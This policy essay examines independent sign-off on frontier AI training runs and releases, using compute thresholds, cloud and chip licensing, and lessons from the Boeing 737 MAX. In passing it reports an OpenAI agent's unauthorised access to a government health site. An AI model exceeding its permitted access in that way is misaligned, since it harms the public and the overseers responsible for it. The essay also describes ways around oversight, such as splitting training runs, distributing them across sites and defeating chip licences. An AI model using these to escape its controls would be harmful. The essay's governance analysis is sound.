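Suppose a developer plans a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the top speed of NVIDIA's H100, which came out in 2022. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume they run at 40% efficiency. Together they perform:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

Dividing 10²⁶ by that figure gives 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The 40% is realistic, since Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38% to 43%.

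| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

An H100 can draw 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling. A building with that much power is hard to hide, whereas the finished weights fit on a few hard drives. Stopping the run also loses little work, because the software regularly saves a copy of the half-trained weights, called a checkpoint, from which training can resume. The developer could still use that checkpoint, so an order to stop should cover checkpoints as well as the chips.

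The last row of the table shows a problem for anyone drafting deadlines, because a run on a million chips could finish while an officer was still reading the application, unless the law made the developer wait.

### What nobody knows at the start

Developers can predict some things about a model before they train it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from runs that used as little as one ten-thousandth of the computing. But no one can tell from the loss whether a model will be able to break into a company's network, and OpenAI acknowledged in the report that some abilities remained hard to predict.

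Italy's Court of Auditors could review the Messina bridge from its plans, but nobody can yet tell from a training plan which dangerous abilities a model will have. At this stage an officer could sensibly check the conditions of the run instead, such as who can access the weights, how well the developer has isolated its test environments and what its smaller models did. The Hugging Face breach showed that these checks are worth having.

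### The thresholds now in law

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks, then duties to test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | A public report by the time of release, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | A public report by the time of release, and incident reports within 72 hours |

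Developers can notify the EU before training ends. The Act's preamble points out that they reserve computing power in advance, so they can tell while a model is still being trained that it will exceed the Act's threshold.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of a model and intends to use that much computing, but its main report is due only when the developer makes the model available to others. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An official might learn from a summary that an unreleased model was dangerous, but the statute requires developers to report and disclose, and does not require an official to approve the training.

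New York's rules are nearly identical. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same definition of a frontier model, and the governor signed the final version on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. BillTrack50's summary of the bill says that large developers must also file disclosure statements with a new state office and help pay for it, and that a first violation can cost up to $1 million. These requirements are closer to registration than to permission. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, which leaves the state with less independent evidence.

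In October 2023, US President Joe Biden issued an executive order requiring companies to report actual or planned training above 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which is exactly the combined top speed of the 100,000 chips in the example. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Computing power is a rough indicator of how dangerous a model is. A common rule of thumb is that a training run's FLOP equals six times the number of weights in use times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from a Chinese developer, gives 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by this rule. That is about a third of the EU's threshold, yet the model rivalled the leading closed models when it came out.

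Better training methods also make a fixed computing threshold less effective over time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later with an eighth of the computing. To address this, California lets its Department of Technology advise legislators on changing who is covered, according to a State Assembly analysis.

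Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. This seems right for a signature rule. Developers whose training runs exceed the threshold would have to apply for a signature, and the officer would use other evidence to decide whether to sign.

### What counts as one run?

A rule that requires a signature before a training run needs to define when a run begins and ends, because developers do not train in one unbroken stretch. Meta's Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions in 54 days. If every restart counted as a new run, the officer would sign nearly nine times a day. But a developer could keep training the same model for years under one approval if restarts never counted.

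California and New York avoid part of this problem by counting the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model on text and then another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the threshold of 10²⁶, but the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the model crosses the threshold two-thirds of the way through the second stage. A signature due "before the run" would come after most of the computation, unless the developer had to declare the planned total at the outset.

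Reinforcement learning was once a small addition at the end of training. By July 2025, xAI was describing the reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as "at pretraining scale", meaning about as large as the first stage of training. A model practises carrying out tasks during reinforcement learning, so an officer who looked only at the first stage would miss much of what makes the model dangerous.

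Companies could also stay below a threshold by splitting the work. The two state laws cover a person who has used, or intends to use, the full amount of computing. This sensibly exempts a hobbyist who lightly alters a huge open model, but two unrelated companies that each did half the training might both argue that they were exempt too. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, by contrast, generally treat a company that modifies another's model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original computing.

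A training run also doesn't have to happen in one place. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that let eight groups of chips train a much smaller model together while exchanging 500 times less data than usual. If the method works as well for frontier models, inspectors could no longer assume that a large run needs one enormous building. The rule would have to apply to the total computing used across all sites.

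The thresholds don't count the computing that a finished model uses when it answers. A model given more time to reason can solve harder problems with no change to its weights and no new training to report. The officer's tests should therefore allow the model as much run-time computing as a well-funded user could afford.

### A licence to train

The simplest proposal is a licence. A developer planning a run above a threshold would describe it to a regulator and could not start without approval. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues discuss licences for both development and deployment. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where evidence suggested large-scale harm was possible and other rules looked inadequate, and they warned that introducing it too soon could burden developers.

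A licence needs no new technology, and the EU's notification rule already identifies most of the companies that would apply. But there is still no standard for refusing one, and SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, shows how easily the decision can return to the developer. According to the California State Assembly, the bill used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, with a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning. A draft recorded by LegiPlex would have let the developer determine, before training, whether its model qualified for an exemption from some duties.

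Kapoor and Narayanan objected in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that training costs fall too fast for any regulator to keep capable models in a few hands, and that licences would entrench the largest companies. Falling costs are a strong objection to a rule meant to last for decades, but a weaker one to a rule meant to delay the most powerful model of the moment, which still takes a great deal of hardware to train.

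### Data centres that refuse unapproved jobs

A licence would be easier to enforce if the owner of the chips also had to check for it. Heim, Fist and colleagues propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies verify what large customers are doing and act against those that break the rules. The companies would not need to read a customer's code or data. They already know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and the pattern of activity can help show whether the job is training a model or running one.

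A company that rents out 20,000 of the chips in the example for 30 days could calculate that the customer performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, well below California's threshold. But a customer who rented as much from each of five companies would reach the threshold, and none of the companies would know unless they reported to a common office.

Cloud companies already collect the basic measurements for billing. Confirming finer details of a job without seeing confidential material is harder. The proposal describes privacy as a critical challenge and argues that the scheme would need international agreement, because a customer refused in one country could go to a provider in another.

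A bigger gap is that some frontier developers, such as Google, own their data centres and would be checking themselves. In those cases an officer would need a right to inspect the site and its records, perhaps with electricity bills as a cross-check.

### Chips that need a renewable licence

A chip could also enforce the limit itself. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), Petrie describes a design called offline licensing. The regulator issues a licence that allows a chip a set number of operations, and signs it with a private key, much as a developer signs a model. The chip's built-in software checks the signature, counts down the operations, and disables the chip when none are left. For the run in the example, each chip would need 10²¹ operations. A weekly licence would cover about a quarter of that, so if the regulator refused to renew it, the run would stop within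 days.

Petrie thought a software update could let existing chips support this within about a year, if they had certain common security features. Public documents suggested that the H100 had them. He acknowledged that someone with physical access could defeat the system, although doing so reliably on thousands of chips might be expensive.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sturdier version, with a separate processor to monitor the chip and a tamper-resistant casing, but much of it still needs development. In August 2025 NVIDIA publicly rejected kill switches in its chips, arguing that hackers would exploit them. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable, because anyone who stole the regulator's key or blocked the renewals could interfere with a large part of the world's AI computing. As far as is publicly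 known, no AI chip on general sale needs a regulator's licence to run.

Even a secure version of the licence would limit how much a chip computes without showing what the work is for. The same chips may train a model one week and serve hospitals the next, so the officer would need some way to link a licence to a particular run. Shavit suggested one in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on, and inspectors later check that the developer's training records account for it. The paper leaves several technical problems open, including how a developer would prove that its records are true.

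### One signature or several?

A single signature at the start comes before the developer has spent the money, and it gives both sides certainty. But the officer would have to judge a model that does not exist yet, and would probably either approve nearly everything or base refusals on guesswork.

There is a precedent for checking along the way. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which means computing adjusted for better methods, even if this happened in the middle of a run. The company tested its own models, but an outside officer could use a similar schedule. If the developer's last approved model had used 10²⁵ FLOP, the 29-day run might need approval at these points:

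1. Before the start, for the planned total, the security of the weights and the isolation of the test environments.
2. At 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on about day 12, after tests on a saved copy.
3. At the end of the first stage, before reinforcement learning.
4. At set intervals during reinforcement learning, and before staff use the model for real work.

At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle would cost $4.8 million a day, or $14.4 million for three days of tests. The developer could avoid most of that cost by continuing to train while the officer tested a saved copy of the model, and would lose the three days' work only if the officer refused to sign. This is reasonable in the first stage of training, when the model mainly learns to predict text. It is riskier during reinforcement learning, when the model may be acting through software tools and could do damage before the results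 came back, so training should probably pause for tests at that stage.

Tests on a half-trained model can also be misleading. The model may have abilities that are hard to bring out before fine-tuning, so the officer would need to fine-tune the copy a little before testing it. Even with a good result, the officer would know little about what the next stage of training might add, so another checkpoint would follow that stage.

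By day 25 the developer in the example would have spent about $120 million, and an officer who wanted to stop the run would be under heavy pressure to prove that the model was dangerous, much like Thiokol's engineers before the *Challenger* launch. Legislators could put the burden of proof back on the developer by making each approval expire at a stated number of FLOP. An officer who had doubts, or simply had no results yet, would not have to order a halt, because the approval would already have expired.

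### Florida's request to a court

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for outside control over training without waiting for a new law. On 28 September 2026 he asked a state court in Highlands County to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). He wanted a temporary injunction, an order that applies while a case is under way. He also asked the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the product's safety.

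The request is part of a lawsuit that Florida's attorney general filed in June, which Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* lists as Attorney General of the State of Florida v. OpenAI Global LLC. The complaint relies on public nuisance and on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September.

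The motion cites as evidence the Hugging Face breach, attempted hacks of US government websites and an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. It also cites reports of tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere. Walker and Lotz (2026) pointed out in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that most of the incidents investigated so far had caused no known harm outside the companies.

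Uthmeier's cleverest argument is that OpenAI had already called for limits on itself. He says in the motion that its leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI, which had recently paused some training voluntarily, answered that safety starts with what companies do themselves and that it wanted rules for the whole industry. The second point is a fair objection to an order against one company, since its rivals could carry on training.

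Consumer-protection law is also an awkward basis for this part of the request. It can readily support an order about advertising or children's data, but it contains no standard for a training run. To grant the request, a judge would have to decide what an independent guardrail is and who should check it, and would probably face a dispute over whether a Florida court can control computers in other states. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

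## Who could hold the second signature, and what would make it independent?

A government testing institute would probably be the best second signatory for frontier AI, as long as developers could not choose its staff and ministers could not quietly overrule them. A private auditor could do much of the testing, but a developer that picks and pays its auditor can also replace one who refuses. American aircraft certification shows the danger. The regulator let Boeing employees approve parts of the 737 MAX on its behalf, and two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

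### Five possible officers

The table shows how each arrangement would normally work in the United States without a new law to change it.

| Candidate | Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the officer? | What evidence can the officer demand? | What follows a wrong signature? | What follows a wrong refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing institute | Its parent department appoints and dismisses; Congress pays | Only what developers volunteer | Public blame, but rarely personal damages | A court may set the refusal aside, usually without damages |
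| Minister or agency head | The President appoints, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss; Congress pays | Whatever existing statutes allow | Political blame, perhaps dismissal | The same court challenge, plus lobbying |
| Licensed private auditor | The developer chooses, pays and can drop the auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Negligence claims and perhaps loss of the licence | Loss of the client |
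| Independent board committee | The board or a parent body appoints and removes; the company usually pays | Company files, mostly through managers | Lawsuits that are hard to win | Pressure from managers and investors |
| Court-appointed monitor | A judge appoints and dismisses; the company usually pays | Whatever the court order grants | Usually no personal liability | The developer can ask the judge to overrule it |

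A public official and a private auditor have reasons to err in opposite directions. People would blame the official for a disaster but might never notice the benefits lost to a mistaken refusal, so the official has reason to be too cautious. The auditor has reason to be too lenient, because it loses a client soon after refusing, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear or never be traced to the auditor.

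The United States already has a government AI institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that the government could assess frontier models itself, because there are only about five frontier developers and private assessors are most useful when there is too much work for officials. Government testers could also work more closely with people who hold classified knowledge of weapons. But they would have to be recruited from the companies they check, so Khan recommends cooling-off periods and rules against handling a former employer's case.

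An agency head has more authority than a tester but less protection from dismissal. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the sole head of a powerful agency from dismissal by the President. An American AI officer with a veto might therefore lack the job security of the magistrates who refused the visa for the Messina bridge. Congress could address this by requiring the officer to ask a federal judge to block a release, since the President cannot dismiss federal judges.

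A court-appointed monitor has a judge's protection, but courts normally appoint one only after a lawsuit, and the monitor covers only the company in that case. The parties may also fight over who chooses the monitor. In 2024 Boeing and the Justice Department agreed to a plea deal over the 737 MAX that included an independent monitor. The judge rejected the deal, partly because the court would have had too little say over the monitor. Under the agreement that replaced it in 2025, Boeing would hire a compliance consultant.

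### How Boeing's employees signed for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part. It therefore delegates some certification tasks to Boeing employees under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, as Claims Journal (2020) explains. These employees review designs and test results and can sign on the FAA's behalf. Boeing selects them and pays their salaries. Under an older system, the FAA appointed such people individually and dealt with them directly.

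American aviation delegated certification work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer, and a manufacturer's engineers often know a design best. The 737 MAX showed that this arrangement can fail when the manufacturer is in a hurry. The plane had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it before the crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019.

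A smaller fault shows that someone authorised to act for the FAA could know about a problem when the FAA did not. The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when readings differed between its two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure how steeply the wing meets the air. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that the alert did not work on more than 80% of the planes. The company decided to wait nearly three years to fix it, and did not tell the FAA, airlines or pilots until after the first crash. According to the House Transportation Committee's *DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA*, a Boeing employee with delegated FAA authority had agreed to the delay. The FAA's acting head later wrote that safety rules had not required the alert, so the employee may not have broken any rule.

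House investigators also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey. Of the authorised employees who answered, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. The Senate Commerce Committee published an account of a more direct conflict, in which a man named Kucera had to prepare General Electric engines for an inspection and also carry out that inspection for the FAA. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed".

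Government officials gave way too. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the committee faulted the FAA for siding with Boeing against the recommendations of the agency's own inspectors. The inspectors were paid by the government, but their managers could still overrule them.

### What changed after the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve each person who signs on its behalf and allows those people to speak to FAA staff directly. A supervisor who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty. Before delegating decisions on certain critical systems, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

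The Act also set up an expert panel, and the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on the panel's report in 2024. The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through pay or furlough rankings. The reforms gave the signatories more protection, but Boeing still paid them.

The FAA can also take back work it has delegated. It stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX planes in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them in alternate weeks, with the FAA issuing them in the other weeks. An AI regulator could threaten to take work back from auditors only if its own staff could do that work.

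### Auditors whom developers choose and pay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI regulation to resemble the FAA's. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes that either a government agency or private organisations authorised by the government should test frontier models. Private testers would need the protections that Congress added after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and probably stronger ones.

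Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors under the White House accord, but it has few such protections. President Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Wheeler objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

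Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then assess them. It could also accept a narrow brief and produce a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so stricter qualifications could bring it business and keep out competitors. That is a reason for caution about her proposed remedies, including accreditation, but the gaps she describes are real. Another auditor made a similar appeal in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Without common standards, a developer has little reason to pay more for an auditor who is more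 likely to object.

An AI auditor would be somewhat freer than Boeing's authorised employees, because an outside firm can have other clients. But an auditor who specialises in frontier models has very few possible clients, and losing one could seriously hurt its business. Financial auditing offers some precedents. Since 2002, US law has barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the listed companies they audit, and has required the lead partner to leave the audit after five years.

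Closer access can make auditors less independent. In September Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors need to question staff, since a million documents can be as useless as none. But he warned that auditors who have a desk in the building and go to staff drinks find it harder to criticise their new friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

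Amodei would let Anthropic redact proprietary or security-sensitive material from the evaluators' findings, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Edwards doubts that this distinction would hold in practice, because redactions are political and commercial decisions. A countersigning officer should at least receive the unredacted findings and settle any dispute about what the public may read.

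Anthropic (2026) suggested several ways to make evaluators more independent in its Advanced AI Framework, a legislative proposal published in June. Evaluators would disclose their funding and conflicts of interest, and might be paid from a common industry fund. To stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Random assignment is probably the most useful of these measures, because a developer that doesn't choose its evaluator can't reward it with repeat business. But it requires a decent supply of evaluators, and Anthropic concedes that the field is not yet mature.

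### Who wants a power to block releases?

In September 2026 twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media, wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They argue that companies can limit voluntary access, and they want more examination of models before internal and external use. They do not explicitly ask for a veto over releases, but a binding standard for unreleased models would have little effect if nobody could stop a model that failed it.

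Anthropic goes further and says there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. Under one of its options, an agency could act in any of four situations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

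The agency could then seek fines or a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use. These cases involve biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, or automated research that could worsen those dangers.

This is weaker than a countersignature, because a developer would not need anyone's approval before each release. As a safeguard against overreach, Anthropic also suggests barring the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency could then do nothing if it disagreed with a qualified evaluator's favourable report. The evaluator would effectively hold the second signature on safety, which makes the choice of evaluator even more important.

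OpenAI's blueprint from the same month, which Khan reproduces and criticises, would require testing by CAISI before the most capable models reach the public. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. OpenAI wants to avoid a single institutional gatekeeper. Khan accepts that aim as legitimate but replies that neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe.

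Developers' support deserves some weight, since Anthropic is asking for rules that could stop its own products. But Anthropic would also benefit if the rules slowed its competitors, and it proposed the limits on the agency's power.

### Delay, capture and political abuse

A slow office could hold back useful models, including those that defenders need. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) says the federal government's voluntary framework already allows up to thirty days of access before release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that a developer's own employees may face limits on using the model during that time.

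The best answer to this objection is that there would be few reviews. If five developers each submitted six models a year and every review took thirty days, the office would have about two and a half reviews open at a time (5 × 6 × 30 ÷ 365). Khan reads a House draft as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI. Even if only half of that went to reviews, the office could spend about $1.7 million on each. Hiring enough experts would be harder than funding the reviews.

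Large companies might welcome a costly review that kept out start-ups, and might shape the tests in their favour. Khan warns that a neutral law that relies on industry-written benchmarks would in effect let the industry regulate itself. She wants the methods published and a public body to have the final say over them.

Thresholds can also protect small firms. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. But a small company with an unusually dangerous model would escape review. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually be necessary.

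A President could use a release veto to punish a company for criticism or force concessions from it. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to shut down two models, illustrates the danger of political abuse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described the government's stated security concerns as undefined.

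But the government issued that order without any AI licensing law, so declining to legislate a veto would not protect developers from this kind of pressure. A narrow law could protect them better if it listed the permitted grounds for a veto, required officials to treat equally capable models alike and gave developers a quick hearing. Congress would also have to stop officials from using export controls to get around those limits, which would be difficult because the President has wide powers over national security.

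### Free speech, foreign rivals and blame

American courts are suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films. It held that a censor must quickly either license a film or go to court to block it, and must prove there that the law does not protect the film. If judges treated model weights like films, they would probably strike down a rule that let a refusal to sign stand until the developer won a lawsuit.

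Legislators could follow the *Freedman* rules from the start, at least for open releases. The officer could impose a short hold and would then have to persuade a judge to extend it. This would also answer much of the due-process objection, because the developer would see the evidence and could contest it. But the officer would have to prove danger, which Thiokol's engineers could not do before the *Challenger* launch. A hosted service looks more like running a product than publishing, so the developer might have to prove that the service is safe, but the courts have not settled this.

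Foreign developers could keep releasing models while American ones waited. This is the hardest objection to answer, because no domestic officer can stop foreign developers. Still, a thirty-day review delays a release without stopping the developer's work on its next model. A binding rule would also apply to every domestic competitor at once, unlike a voluntary pause. The objection would be much stronger if reviews regularly took six months.

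A signature could also help a developer escape blame, by letting it tell a court that the government had approved the model. The Supreme Court has ruled both ways on whether federal approval protects a company from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that FDA approval of a medical device blocked many injury claims under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient sue over a drug whose label the FDA had approved. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay over $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about the MAX, even though the FAA had certified the plane.

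The statute should therefore address liability directly. Anthropic proposes that compliance with federal rules should not by itself give a developer immunity or even a presumption in its favour. A jury could still consider an officer's approval of the model as one piece of evidence about whether the developer took reasonable care.

### What the statute would have to settle

A law that merely required "independent approval" would leave the important decisions to the first dispute. It would need at least seven rules:

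1. The grounds for refusal should be few and written down: missing evidence, inadequate access, a conflicted evaluator, or a significant risk of catastrophe in a listed category. The officer should be able to rely on the institute's own tests, so that a lenient private report does not settle the matter.
2. A refusal should come with written reasons that identify the exact version of the model, the evidence and what the developer could change. The officer could keep dangerous technical details out of the public copy, but the developer and any judge should see them.
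3. The deadline might be thirty days from a complete application, with one extension of thirty days. The officer should have to declare the application complete or incomplete within a few days, or the clock might never start.
4. The law must say what happens if the officer stays silent. Under OpenAI's blueprint, as with Italy's Court of Auditors, a missed deadline would let the act go ahead. Khan objects that the check would then be weakest when the office was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. After that extension, silence could reasonably allow a hosted release, which the developer can withdraw. For an open release, the officer should have to ask a judge for more time.
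5. A named deputy should cover absences and conflicts of interest. After a refusal, the developer should not be able to take the same evidence to the deputy or a new auditor.
6. An appeal should go to a court with technical advisers and a short deadline of its own. The court should decide whether the officer followed the rules and had enough evidence. For an open release, the officer may have to bring the case.
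7. If the law allows a political override, one named official, such as the President, should sign it and publish the reasons with the officer's refusal attached. Congress should receive both documents before the release, except in an emergency. As with Italy's registration with reservation, the override should not count as approval.
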